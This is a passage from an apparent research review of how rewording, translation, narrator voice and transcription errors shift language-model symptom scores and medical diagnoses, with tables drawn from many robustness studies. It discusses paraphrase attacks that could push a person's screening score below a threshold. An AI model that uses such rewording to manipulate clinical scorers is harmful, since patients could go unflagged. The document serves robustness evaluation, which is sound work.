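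Averaging the entailment probabilities for the two directions can let through a rewording that loses information. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.97 that "tired every day" entails "often tired", and 0.05 for the reverse. The average is 0.51. Kassem and Saad discarded paraphrases below 0.50 when they selected training examples, so this one would pass, even though it loses the specific frequency needed to score the PHQ-8. Requiring a high probability in each direction would reject it. This rule would also reject added details. If a person says only that they sleep badly, a rewording that says "most nights" fails because the original does not entail it.

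In a small human check, three annotators judged whether each of 36 paraphrases had kept the sentiment of its original. For 72% of them, a majority said it had, compared with 51.5% and 32.2% for two earlier sentence-level attacks. More than a quarter of the paraphrases therefore failed on sentiment, which is a coarser test than any symptom item.

Interviews are also difficult for an entailment model because replies often make sense only with the question. "About the same, maybe four" could refer to hours of sleep or to nights of bad sleep. The model needs the interviewer's question as input along with both versions of the reply. Someone also has to check that it distinguishes "several days" from "more than half the days", since that difference alone can change a PHQ-8 score by one grade.

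## Tests of wording on mental-health text

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how a language model's symptom scores change when a person's messages are reworded but keep their clinical meaning. In 2024, *The Role of Humanization and Robustness of Large Language Models* called for adversarial tests based on how people with depression write. It argued that a model should ignore accidental differences in phrasing but still recognise the vocabulary and sentence patterns typical of these users.

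In the closest experiments, researchers changed pronouns, corrupted posts at random, translated them, or compared human and machine transcripts of the same speech. None of them chose a change because it altered the model's output, so these experiments test natural or random variation rather than attacks.

### Invariance and directional tests

An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output and checks that the output stays the same. For example, rewording "I slept badly on ten of the last fourteen nights" as "On ten of the past fourteen nights my sleep was poor" should not change the PHQ-8 sleep grade. A directional test makes a change that should affect the output and checks that the output moves in the right direction. Changing ten nights to three, for instance, should lower the grade. A scorer has to pass both kinds of test, because one that gave everybody a 1 for sleep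 would pass every invariance test of the sleep grade.

In *DECK*, Novikova and Shkaruta (2022) applied both kinds to BERT and two of its variants, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which they had trained to label a text as depressed or not depressed. They adapted the method from CheckList, a 2020 framework for testing language programs one skill at a time. The training data came from three collections: 23,454 tweets, about half of them by people who had reported a depression diagnosis; 546 tweets about depression or other diseases; and the DAIC-WOZ interviews, cut into single utterances.

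Two of the 23 tests were invariance tests, which swapped "he" and "she". Seventeen were directional tests, which added a sentence to the end of the text. The program failed if its confidence fell by more than 0.1 when the added sentence described a symptom, or rose by more than 0.1 when it described the absence of one. The table gives failure rates for RoBERTa, the most accurate of the three programs.

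| Change to the text | Disease tweets | Self-reported diagnosis tweets | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He" becomes "she" | 0% | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| "She" becomes "he" | 0% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Added sentence about poor or excessive sleep | 22.8% | 30.2% | 22.2% |
| Added sentence about tiredness | 29.8% | 32.9% | 22.1% |
| Added sentence about feeling rested | 28.1% | 19.9% | 0.1% |

A program passed a directional test even if its confidence didn't change, so these failures are more serious than they look. Sentences about bad sleep or tiredness moved the output clearly in the wrong direction in about a quarter of cases. All three programs did worst on the sentences about suicidal thoughts. Ordinary accuracy had almost no correlation with the directional results.

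The interview results also show that a model can pass an invariance test even if it can barely detect depression. RoBERTa passed about 99% of the pronoun swaps, although it had learned almost nothing from the interviews. It scored 51% on a measure of how well it ranked depressed speakers above non-depressed ones, where guessing gives 50%.

The remaining four tests replaced "I" with "he", "she" or "they" in texts from people without depression, or did the reverse in texts from people with it. Novikova and Shkaruta included them because people with depression tend to use more first-person pronouns. In a clinical conversation, though, this swap changes who has the symptom. Nguyen, Yates and colleagues (2022) used that fact in *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* to train nine classifiers, one for each PHQ-9 symptom. They changed "I" to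 "she" in posts where someone described a symptom, and used the results as examples of posts without the symptom. They also changed "tired" to "never tired" for the same purpose.

DECK is now mainly of historical interest because its models are old. Its invariance tests covered only the gender of a third person, and none of its tests reworded a symptom.

### Random changes to posts and answers

In *TrustMH-Bench*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One task was to sort social-media posts by mental disorder. A program altered the posts at three strengths, with changes such as typing errors, look-alike letters, deleted or inserted words, and added negations. At the highest strength, each word had a 20% chance of being deleted.

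Every model became less accurate as the changes grew stronger. The accuracy of Simpsybot, a model specialised for counselling, fell from 50% to 21%. Much of this loss may be unavoidable, since deleting "not" from "I am not sleeping" changes its meaning. The results do not separate errors caused by lost information from those caused by the models' fragility.

A similar problem affects a test from outside mental health whose output, a grade, is closer to a symptom score. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a program altered students' answers before a language model graded them. Replacing words with synonyms reduced the reliability of the grades more than any other change, including typing errors. Paraphrasing had a negligible or slightly positive effect. In some cases where the model wrongly rejected an answer, the synonym had changed the meaning or broken the grammar, as the earlier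 research on synonym attacks would predict. Paraphrases did more harm than synonyms in *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, so which does more harm probably depends on how well each program rewrites. Neither result shows which kind of attack would work better on a symptom scorer.

### Direct and indirect expressions of suicidal thoughts

People often express suicidal thoughts indirectly, and this is the most serious case in which wording could affect a model's judgement. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test set called DeepSuiMind to study it. A language model wrote the messages, and the team kept the 1,308 that two annotators both judged to contain suicidal thoughts. Eight models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then replied to every message.

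Li and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether each reply was suitable, meaning that it did not make the distress worse, went beyond general reassurance and encouraged the person to seek support. The share of suitable replies ranged from 36% for Llama 3.1 70B to 86% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Despite the paper's title, these figures do not measure how often the models detected suicidal thoughts, because a model can detect them and still reply badly, or suggest professional help by default without detecting them.

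The test set has no explicit versions of the same messages for comparison. Li and colleagues instead ran the messages again with a warning in the model's instructions that mentioned existential concerns but not suicide. Harmful replies became rarer for seven of the eight models, but the share of suitable replies fell for six of them, including DeepSeek-R1, where it fell from 61% to 34%. If the models had replied badly mainly because they missed the hint, the warning should have raised the share of suitable replies.

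*Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues, 2025) reports detection rates on a 1,605-message version of DeepSuiMind and on Reddit posts in which suicidal thoughts are mostly explicit. Half of the Reddit posts came from a suicide-support forum and half from a forum for teenagers. The researchers tested GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini with three instructions each: one balanced, one sceptical, and one that told the model to flag even faint signs. They also tested a BERT model trained on other posts from the same two forums.

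| Model and instruction | Suicidal posts detected, Reddit | Suicidal messages detected, DeepSuiMind |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, balanced | 84.8% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5, sceptical | 89.9% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5, flag faint signs | 99.98% | 99.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, balanced | 90.5% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, sceptical | 93.4% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, flag faint signs | 99.7% | 97.9% |
| BERT | 96.7% | 88.5% |

GPT-5 missed nearly half of the indirect messages under the balanced instruction, but GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, detected a higher share of the indirect messages than of the explicit posts under two of its three instructions. Indirect wording was not harder for every model. Changing the instruction made the largest difference in the table, raising GPT-5's detection rate from 52% to 99% on the same messages.

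That gain came with false positives. Based on the Reddit figures from Song and colleagues, only about 55% of the posts that GPT-5 flagged under the most sensitive instruction came from the suicide-support forum. DeepSuiMind can't be used to measure false positives because every message in it expresses suicidal thoughts, so a program that flagged everything would score 100%.

The two collections also differ in more than directness. People wrote the Reddit posts, while a language model wrote the DeepSuiMind messages, which are two and a half times as long on average. A fair test of wording would need pairs of messages that expressed the same thoughts with the same severity, which neither team had.

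### The same post in English and Chinese

Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, compared ratings of English social-media posts with ratings of their Chinese translations. GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B rated the depression in each version as minimal, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers translated the posts with DeepL, used GPT-4.1 to check that the meaning matched, and inspected a sample by hand. They used each model's most common answer from 30 ratings of each version, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the differences between the English and Chinese ratings.

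Accuracy barely changed between English and Chinese, but both models rated more posts too low in Chinese. GPT-4o was right 44.6% of the time in English and 43.3% in Chinese, and Qwen3 went from 44.7% to 41.7%. GPT-4o rated 43 posts too low only in Chinese and 11 too low only in English. For Qwen3 the counts were 46 and 17. The downward shift was largest for posts whose correct rating was moderate or severe. Accuracy alone would have hidden most of this shift, because both models tended to rate milder posts too high and the shift corrected some of those errors.

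Xu and Hu suggest that the models have absorbed different social attitudes from English and Chinese text. They gave both models questionnaires about the stigma of mental illness, and the answers in Chinese were mostly more stigmatising. On a five-point scale about the shame of seeking help, GPT-4o averaged 2.86 in Chinese and 2.33 in English. The models were also worse in Chinese at spotting stigmatising remarks in conversations. Qwen3 found 44% of them in Chinese and 55% in English. These results fit the explanation but do not prove that stigma lowers the severity ratings.

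The instruction and the post changed language together, so either could have caused the shift. Researchers could separate their effects by giving Chinese instructions with English posts and the reverse. Translation also doesn't keep meaning perfectly constant, although the pattern held when Xu and Hu used another translation method. With those reservations, this is good evidence that a model's judgement of severity can shift in a consistent direction while the reported symptoms stay the same.

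### The same case from a clinician, a relative or a patient

In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) varied style within one language. They wrote 19 cases in three ways: as a clinician's terse notes, a relative's plain account, and a patient's hurried message with missing apostrophes and misspellings. They tried to keep symptoms, duration, severity and effects on daily life the same across versions, and a psychiatrist reviewed the texts over four rounds. The team then asked 41 language models for treatment advice and collected 35,055 replies.

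The recommendations differed with the narrator. Many models answered clinicians as a colleague might in a consultation, and gave relatives and patients simpler, more hedged advice. Some of that difference may be appropriate, since clinicians and patients need different answers to the same question. But a symptom score should not change with the narrator, because the person is tired equally often whoever describes it.

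The texts also show how easily careful writers can leave out a fact needed to score a questionnaire. In the depression case, the clinician's version names the diagnosis and describes symptoms on "most days" for four months. The patient's version mentions the four months but not how many days the symptoms occurred. That frequency hardly matters for a question about treatment, but a PHQ-8 grade depends on it. If a symptom scorer gave these two texts different totals, part of the difference would be correct.

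### Human and machine transcripts of the same speech

The closest evidence with numerical scores comes from speech recognition. *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 111 people in Scotland talking for a minute or two about daily life during the Covid-19 lockdown. Each had filled in the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale on the same day, which gives separate scores for anxiety and depression, each from 0 to 21. Scores of 8 to 10 count as borderline, and scores of 11 or more count as clinical.

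Three small open models estimated both totals from a human transcript and from three machine transcripts, each made by a different version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition system. The machine transcripts had error rates of 8.6% to 10.1%, or about 13 to 15 words in an average transcript of 152 words. Loweimi and colleagues ran each model three times on each transcript and averaged the results. The table shows how much the averages changed from the human transcript to the machine transcripts, with the range across the three versions of Whisper.

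| Model | Average change in anxiety total | Average change in depression total | Estimates that moved by one point or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 0.74–0.87 | 0.75–0.87 | 73–81% |
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | 0.86–1.00 | 0.49–0.52 | 79–80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 1.78–2.06 | 1.45–1.72 | 37–46% |

These changes are small for Phi-4 and Gemma, though a one-point change can move someone from 8 to 7 and out of the borderline band. Loweimi and colleagues report averages, not how many people changed band. Estimates from Llama 3.1 8B, which SINAI's system also uses, changed about twice as much. Some of that change is variation between repeated runs, which also increased when the transcripts were altered. On a scale where 1 means that repeated runs agree perfectly, Llama's agreement fell from 0.75 on the human transcripts to 0.36 with the least accurate version of Whisper for anxiety,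 and from 0.82 to 0.38 for depression.

Many of the differences between transcripts were missing words, because Whisper tends to leave out hesitations such as "erm". Removing an "erm" doesn't change what a person says about their sleep or mood, but the prompt told the models to look for hesitation, and Phi-4 cited "erm" more often than any other word as evidence of anxiety. Phi-4's anxiety estimates correlated slightly better with the questionnaire when it used transcripts from the least accurate Whisper version (0.50) than when it used human transcripts (0.47). Loweimi and colleagues think leaving out the hesitations removed a source of error. However, the most accurate Whisper version gave a lower correlation (0.43), so with 111 people the improvement may be due to chance.

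The models also cited different words for similar scores. On the human transcripts, the estimates from Phi-4 and Gemma were closely correlated (0.84 to 0.87), but the words that any two models cited overlapped by no more than a quarter. If the cited words are the ones that drive the scores, a rewording that works on one model may fail on another, as TextFooler's often did. That assumption is far from certain, because a model's stated reasons can differ from what produced its answer.

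### Why none of this gives an attack success rate

The table compares the experiments by whether the meaning stayed the same and what the model produced, the two points that matter most for symptom scoring.

| Experiment | What changed | Was the meaning the same? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novikova and Shkaruta | Pronouns, or an added sentence | Only when "he" and "she" swapped | Depressed or not, with a confidence |
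| Xiong and colleagues | Random edits to posts | No | Type of disorder |
| *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* | Random edits to student answers | Not always | Grade |
| Li and colleagues | A warning in the instructions | Yes, the messages were identical | Written reply |
| Song and colleagues | Different collections of posts | No | Suicidal or not |
| Xu and Hu | Language of post and instruction | Yes, as far as translation allows | Four levels of severity |
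| Flathers and colleagues | Narrator and style | Mostly | Treatment advice |
| Loweimi and colleagues | Human or machine transcript | Mostly | Two totals from 0 to 21 |

The studies by Xu and Hu and by Loweimi and colleagues together make a reasonable case that severity judgements depend partly on features of language that carry no information about symptoms, which an attacker could exploit. The average effects of natural variation don't show how often an attack would succeed, because an attacker can keep trying new versions of a text until one works.

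Suppose a natural rewording has a 10% chance of moving a certain person's total below the screening threshold. If the chances were independent, an attacker who could try 20 rewordings would have an 88% chance of finding at least one that worked. Real rewordings are not independent, so the figure would probably be lower. The experiments with random edits overstate the model's sensitivity to wording, because they count changes in output that a change in meaning fully justifies.

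## Experiments that reword medical cases

Researchers in general medicine have checked more carefully that a rewording keeps the facts. They reword a case and count how often a model's diagnosis or advice changes. None of them searched for the most damaging wording, so their results mostly show the effects of natural rewording, although one measure comes close to a crude attack.

### A checked set of 1,761 rewordings

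*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) started with 200 multiple-choice questions. Half came from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing questions, and half from DiagnosisQA, a similar but easier set. GPT-4o mini rewrote each question in ten ways: it expanded or added abbreviations, swapped clinical terms for everyday words or the reverse, reordered sentences, switched between active and passive voice, reframed the question, changed the note-taking style or the layout, and trimmed redundant words. The instructions prohibited changes to numbers, negation, timing or severity. The answer options stayed the same.

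Three entailment models then compared each rewording with its original. A rewording passed if at least two of them gave entailment a probability of 0.85 or more in each direction, which is stricter than averaging the two directions. Of the 2,000 candidates, 1,776 passed. Two language models and a clinician then reviewed these separately. The language models rejected 23, but the clinician reinstated eight of those after a second look, leaving 1,761. Only one clinician took part, so the level of agreement between clinicians is unknown.

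The team tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each question, they took the answer letter with the highest probability instead of letting the model write freely. The same text therefore always produced the same answer, so random variation between runs can't explain any of the changes.

In the three measures, x is the original question, R(x) is the set of its accepted rewordings, A(x) is the model's answer, and C(x) is the probability the model gives that answer. The value s(x) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

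- Meaning-preserving variation sensitivity is the share of rewordings that change the answer: MVS(x) = (number of x′ in R(x) with A(x′) ≠ A(x)) ÷ (number of rewordings in R(x)).
- Confidence variation is the average change in the model's confidence: ΔC(x) = average of |C(x) − C(x′)| over all x′ in R(x).
- Worst-case instability is 1 if some wordings of a question get a right answer and others a wrong one, and 0 otherwise: WCI(x) = max s − min s, taken over x and all its rewordings.

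Between 7% and 17% of rewordings changed the answer, depending on the model and the question set. Worst-case instability, the share of questions where at least one wording made the difference between right and wrong, was higher, at 15% to 37%. Llama 3.1 8B was among the steadiest models on DiagnosisQA, where 7% of rewordings changed its answer, but its worst-case instability was still 20%. An attacker who blindly tried nine rewordings of each question and kept any that worked would succeed on roughly that share of questions.

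The changed answers seem to cluster on a minority of questions, probably those where the model was almost undecided. If every question had carried the same independent 7% risk per rewording, nearly half would have had at least one changed answer, but the real figure was much lower. Symptom scores would likely follow the same pattern, with most people's totals unchanged by most rewordings and a few people's easy to change.

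Worst-case instability can make a poor model look good because it doesn't count switches from one wrong answer to another. Qwen 2.5 1.5B had the lowest figure on MedQA, 15%, but answered only 29% of the original questions correctly.

Reframing the question and translating clinical terms into everyday language caused the most changes, while abbreviations and switching between active and passive voice caused few. In *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026), phrasing a question about a treatment positively or negatively also affected the answers, even when the model had the same documents. The developer of a symptom scorer sets the question in advance, so everyday language matters more for symptom scoring than reframing does.

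Alkaeed and colleagues ran the models in compressed form, with each parameter stored in 4 bits to save memory. Llama 3.1 8B's worst-case instability on DiagnosisQA was 20% when compressed, compared with 12% at the full 16 bits. The effect was smaller for most of the other models they retested, and one was more stable on MedQA when compressed. Even so, a clinic that compresses a scorer to fit its own computers should test the compressed copy.

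### Medical training and stability

Some of the 16 models were general models that developers had trained further on medical text. Alkaeed and colleagues paired each of seven such models with a general model of the same family and size. The table shows the results on MedQA, with the general model first in each cell.

| General model and medical version | Correct on original questions | Difference in share of rewordings that changed the answer | Worst-case instability |
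|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MedQwen 2.5 | 29%, 29% | +2.6 points | 15%, 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, MedQwen 2.5 | 40%, 40% | +0.3 points | 36%, 36% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MedLLaMA 3.2 | 54%, 55% | +2.1 points | 33%, 32% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MedQwen 2.5 | 49%, 52% | +5.2 points | 18%, 32% |
| Mistral 7B, BioMistral | 38%, 36% | −0.4 points | 27%, 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MedLLaMA 3 | 66%, 51% | +3.8 points | 26%, 29% |
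| Qwen 3 8B, Qwen 3 Biomedical | 56%, 72% | +3.9 points | 32%, 37% |

A positive difference means that the medical version changed its answer more often, which happened in six of the seven pairs on MedQA but only three of the seven on DiagnosisQA. Only one of the 14 differences, for Qwen 2.5 7B on MedQA, was statistically significant, and with that many comparisons it could easily be chance. The evidence doesn't show that medical training makes models less stable, but it gives no reason to expect more stability either. The clearest example is Qwen 3 Biomedical, whose training raised accuracy by 16 points without making it more stable.

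Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, also found no such pattern, using a simpler measure. GPT-4o mini wrote three paraphrases of each of 150 MedQA questions, and the paraphrase stability score is the share of paraphrases that get the same answer as the original. Of the six models they tested, the most stable and the least stable were both medical models, MedGemma 27B (0.90) and OpenBioLLM 8B (0.49). The general models scored from 0.70 to 0.86.

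GPT-4o mini was also tested, and it scored 0.84. It may process text in its own style more accurately than other models do, so its score isn't strictly comparable with theirs. No clinician checked the paraphrases. In the paper's worked example, the paraphrase that changed GPT-4o mini's diagnosis mentions a newborn's "distinct facial features", where the original names a small jaw and a cleft palate. If the full paraphrase is equally vague, it leaves out diagnostic information, which could justify the different diagnosis.

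These scores are also hard to interpret because a model's answers can change even when the wording doesn't. When Bolla and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini the same question ten times in the same words, 92% of its answers agreed on average. Two single runs agree less often than that, so this variation could account for much of the 16% of answers that changed under paraphrase. OpenBioLLM's answers agreed 73% of the time when questions were repeated but only 49% when they were paraphrased, so rewording probably did affect that model.

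### The same illness in three voices

Alkaeed's rewordings stay close to the original text, but Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) changed far more of it in *Same Illness, Different Voice*. They had a Google model retell each of 1,000 MedQA cases three times, in the voices of a clinician, a patient under financial and work strain ("socioeconomic"), and a patient whose speech is shaped by family, tradition and bodily metaphor ("cultural"). A second model call checked that each retelling contained every fact of the original, and the model retried those that failed. Three physicians then rated 300 of the retellings and found no missing or altered fact.

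Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters answered every version. Their average accuracy was 63.5% in the clinical voice, 54.6% in the socioeconomic voice and 53.1% in the cultural voice. All twelve did worse in both patient voices, where they made on average 26% more errors than in the clinical voice.

One case describes a shopkeeper with frontotemporal dementia who has no hallucinations. In the cultural version he says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Eight of eleven models diagnosed him correctly from the clinical version, but eight chose Lewy body dementia from the cultural one. Lewy body dementia typically involves visual hallucinations, and Singh and colleagues think the models mistook the metaphor for a symptom. That can't be the whole explanation, because eight also chose Lewy body dementia from the socioeconomic version, in which the man says plainly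 that he isn't seeing things.

Larger models were more accurate (a correlation of 0.51 between size and accuracy) but not less affected by voice (−0.06). The largest, Mistral Small 24B, got 75% right in the clinical voice and 64% on average in the patient voices. Twelve models are too few to rule out a modest benefit from size.

The patient retellings differ from the clinical ones in voice, but they are also more than twice as long. Only about half give the patient's age as a number, and most add some detail that could matter medically, such as a home remedy. Singh and colleagues tested these differences separately and found that neither length nor added detail predicted the size of the accuracy gap, though a missing age explained a little of it. In the 106 questions where both patient versions stated the age and added at most one relevant detail, the gap was 6.5 points, compared with about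 9.6 overall. In another 84 questions, the generator had pasted the whole original case after the patient's story, and the models still did 6.8 points worse than with the clinical version.

The Google model wrote the patient voices at a much higher temperature, a setting that makes its word choice more random, and the effect of this difference remains untested. The patient voices were also in the first person, while the clinical voice was in the third. The experiment shows that these retellings lower accuracy even when they contain the facts, but it does not show which of their features is responsible.

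Singh and colleagues also tried to close the gap by changing the instruction or having the model convert the story into another form before answering. The table gives averages for the eleven models that could follow these procedures.

| Method | Correct, clinical voice | Correct, patient voices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 points |
| Reason step by step | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 points |
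| Instruction to ignore the patient's style | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 points |
| Both of these | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 points |
| Fill in a form, then answer from the form | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 points |
| Rewrite as a clinical case, then answer from the rewrite | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 points |

The form and the rewrite both halved the gap, but the form did so by making the models worse in every voice. The rewrite improved the models' results on the patient voices by 3.9 points and worsened them on the clinical voice by 1.2 points. About a third of the rewrites of patient stories also gave a numeric age that the story didn't contain, and some included invented vital signs, test results or doses. A similar rewriting step in a symptom scorer could add a false frequency for a symptom.

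### Typos, hedges and exclamations

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) made smaller changes to messages that patients might send. They started with 61 cancer cases and 147 Reddit posts that asked for medical advice. Some of their changes were mechanical, such as typos, extra spaces or all capitals. For others, they used Llama 3 8B to make the patient sound unsure, with words like "maybe" and "sort of", or more colourful, with words like "wow" and "really". Two other changes altered or removed the patient's gender. Four models, including GPT-4, replied to each version three times. The team recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral.

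The following figures exclude the variation found by rerunning the unaltered messages. Typos changed the advice on managing at home in an additional 7.0% of cases, extra spaces in 6.4%, unsure language in 9.8% and colourful language in 12.9%. Advice on whether to see a clinician changed less often, in 3.1% of cases for typos and 5.4% for colourful language. The changes often reduced the care recommended, including for patients who clinicians thought needed it.

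The results for typos and spaces are the easiest to interpret because those changes don't alter any facts. The results for hedges and intensifiers are harder to interpret. These words may not affect whether a patient should visit a clinic, but they can justify a different score on a scale that measures distress.

The team also tested simulated consultations between a model and a patient, leaving out the unsure and colourful versions. The remaining changes lowered diagnostic accuracy by about 7 points. Accuracy fell about as much in the three conversational formats (6.9 to 7.6 points) as on written versions of the same cases (7.5 points), so the format seems to have made little difference, although the team describes the problem as worse in conversation.

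A follow-up paper, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), addressed the objection that such changes might alter the case. Physicians judged the original and altered versions, with no physician seeing two versions of the same case, and the team kept only the cases where the majority gave the same recommendation both times. On these cases, changes of gender and tone lowered accuracy by an average of 14.2 points for DeepSeek-R1 32B, 13.0 for Qwen 2.5 32B, 3.6 for GPT-4o and 1.3 for MedGemma 27B. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but it was stable partly because the team had removed the cases where the majority changed its recommendation. The models' losses are still evidence of a weakness. As the team notes, though, an unchanged yes-or-no decision does not prove that two texts are clinically equivalent. Both can justify a clinic visit while supporting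 different severity grades.

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 36 medical students. The models reacted more than the students to changes in gender and style, but the students changed their recommendations more when an AI-simulated conversation, or a summary of one, replaced the written case. Those formats may have hidden some clinical information. Researchers who use human grades as the standard for a symptom scorer therefore need raters who read the same format as the model.

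### Evidence from stronger models

Most of these models are small or old. The main counter-evidence comes from *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026), which used 115,200 model calls and whose main analysis covers five recent models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Each model received the patient's complaint and history in different registers (levels and styles of speech). It answered every version three times, which gave an estimate of how much its answers varied between identical runs. Changing the register did not alter the diagnosis.

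This conflicts with the result from Singh and colleagues, most likely because the models differed in strength. Other comparisons also found that stronger models were less affected by changes in wording or language. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B gave consistent answers to two phrasings of a question 97.9% of the time, while a 7B model did so only 43.4% of the time. In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues, 2026), physicians scored five models' diagnostic reasoning on 180 cases in English and French. Four models did slightly worse in French, while OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the five, showed no overall difference.

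Among small models, size seems to help much less. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) reports no clear link between size and consistency, and the most consistent model it tested was the least accurate. So a service that runs a small model on its own computers, often for privacy, should not expect the stability of a frontier model.

A model can also recognise depression in both versions of a story but rate one moderate and the other severe. In Xu and Hu's earlier comparison of English and Chinese posts, severity ratings shifted while accuracy barely changed.

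### What carries over to symptom scores

Gourabathina told MIT News that developers often train and test models on exam questions, and that people then use them for quite different tasks, such as judging how severe a case is. Symptom scoring is one of those tasks. Some of its differences from an exam make a score easier to change, and others make it harder.

Adjacent symptom grades are closer together than two diagnoses, which usually differ on several facts. If a model gives grades 1 and 2 for sleep similar probabilities, a small shift in probability can change the grade. A one-grade change is therefore more likely than a changed exam answer, but also less serious unless the total is near the threshold. For a scorer that uses expected values, the variation in confidence gives a rough idea of how much scores could move. In Alkaeed's experiment, it averaged between 0.04 and 0.09. If a rewording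 moved 0.06 of probability from grade 2 to grade 1 on each of the eight PHQ-8 items, the total would fall by 0.48. This would change the decision only for someone whose original total was between 10 and 10.48.

Two experiments with graded outputs give some support to this concern. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), models that read both images and text rated breast scans. Rewording the question changed 5% to 22% of their ratings on BI-RADS, a graded scale of how suspicious a scan looks, and 3% to 38% of their ratings of breast density. Net accuracy never changed by more than 5.4 points because most changes were from one wrong answer to another. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports the same pattern for questions about tissue slides, with 8% to 23% of answers changing and no detectable loss of accuracy. Both experiments reworded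 only the question, not the evidence, so the results apply more to a scorer's prompt than to a patient's words.

*RetiJev* (2026) is closer to this report's topic because it changed the written evidence. A small model trained to grade eye disease from notes in one standard style got 99.6% right on that style, 83.0% on paraphrased notes, and 78.1% when a different model wrote the paraphrases. Two general models without this training lost at most 4 points. Narrow training can therefore make grading from text fragile, although it isn't inherently so. The same could happen to symptom scorers whose output layer was trained on a hundred or so interviews.

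Researchers can separate harmful changes from harmless ones on an exam question because it has one right answer. A symptom score can only be compared with a questionnaire or a rater's score, and both contain error. This makes mistakes harder to identify, because when a reworded interview scores two points lower, the new score might be closer to the truth. Error in the questionnaire or rating doesn't make the scorer more or less sensitive to wording.

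Models probably look more fragile on exam questions than they would as symptom scorers, because exam questions are harder. Most models in Alkaeed's experiment had higher worst-case instability on MedQA than on DiagnosisQA, where they also made fewer errors. Grading "I was tired on ten of the last fourteen days" takes little medical knowledge. MedQA has also been public for years, so models may have seen the original questions in training and do better on them than on any rewording, an advantage they wouldn't have with a patient's interview. Singh and colleagues found almost the same voice gap on questions from the public training and test sets, but their test-set sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

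Experiments on exam cases understate the risk of rewording an interview in one respect. When one phrase in an exam case is unclear, a model can often rely on the patient's age, test results and examination findings. When Bolla and colleagues deleted a symptom that a model had cited as a reason for its answer, the answer changed only 19% of the time. Some of the cited symptoms may never have affected the answer, but other clues in the question may also have been enough to support it. In an interview, a single sentence may contain all the scorer's evidence about a person's sleep, so rewording it changes all the evidence for that item.

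A stronger or weaker word can justify a different symptom score, but it rarely justifies a different answer to an exam question. Researchers who used the exam method and counted every changed score as an error would therefore overstate how often the model is wrong. They would need to test only rewordings that preserve frequency, severity and timing exactly, and a smaller share of candidates would qualify than the 88% that passed Alkaeed's filters.

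## Studies that keep the interview fixed and change the rater

A rewording test compares the score for a person's original words with the score for a reworded version. The difference is evidence that wording affects the score only if it is larger than the variation in scores when the words stay the same. Some of that variation comes from rerunning the same rater, but far more can come from changing the rater's configuration.

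Experiments that vary the rater's configuration don't change the patient's words, so they can't show whether a paraphrase attack would work. They do measure how much scores vary even when the wording stays the same.

### 880 raters for 189 interviews

The largest such experiment, *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026), applied 880 rater configurations to the 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews. Each participant had filled in the PHQ-8 before talking to the virtual interviewer, Ellie, and 57 (30.2%) scored 10 or more.

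The 880 configurations (11 × 5 × 2 × 4 × 2) combine 11 open models, five instructions, two inputs, four answer formats and two scoring methods. Each model read either the participant's words alone or the whole conversation. It rated the eight symptoms with digits, with letters from A ("not at all") to D ("nearly every day"), or with the same letters reversed, or it gave one overall total instead. The score was either the expected value or the most likely answer.

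Lin computed each score from answer probabilities instead of generated text, so the scores barely varied between runs. Repeating 500 of the overall ratings changed one screening decision.

Lin measured how well each rater ranked people with the AUC, the chance that the rater gives a higher score to a random person above the questionnaire threshold than to a random person below it. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUCs ranged from 0.34 to 0.88, and 540 of the 880 raters reached 0.70, a common minimum. On average, two raters drawn at random from these 540 gave opposite decisions for 40% of participants. No participant got the same decision from all 880 raters. Half of the 880 gave a positive screen to one participant whose PHQ-8 total was 5, well below the threshold.

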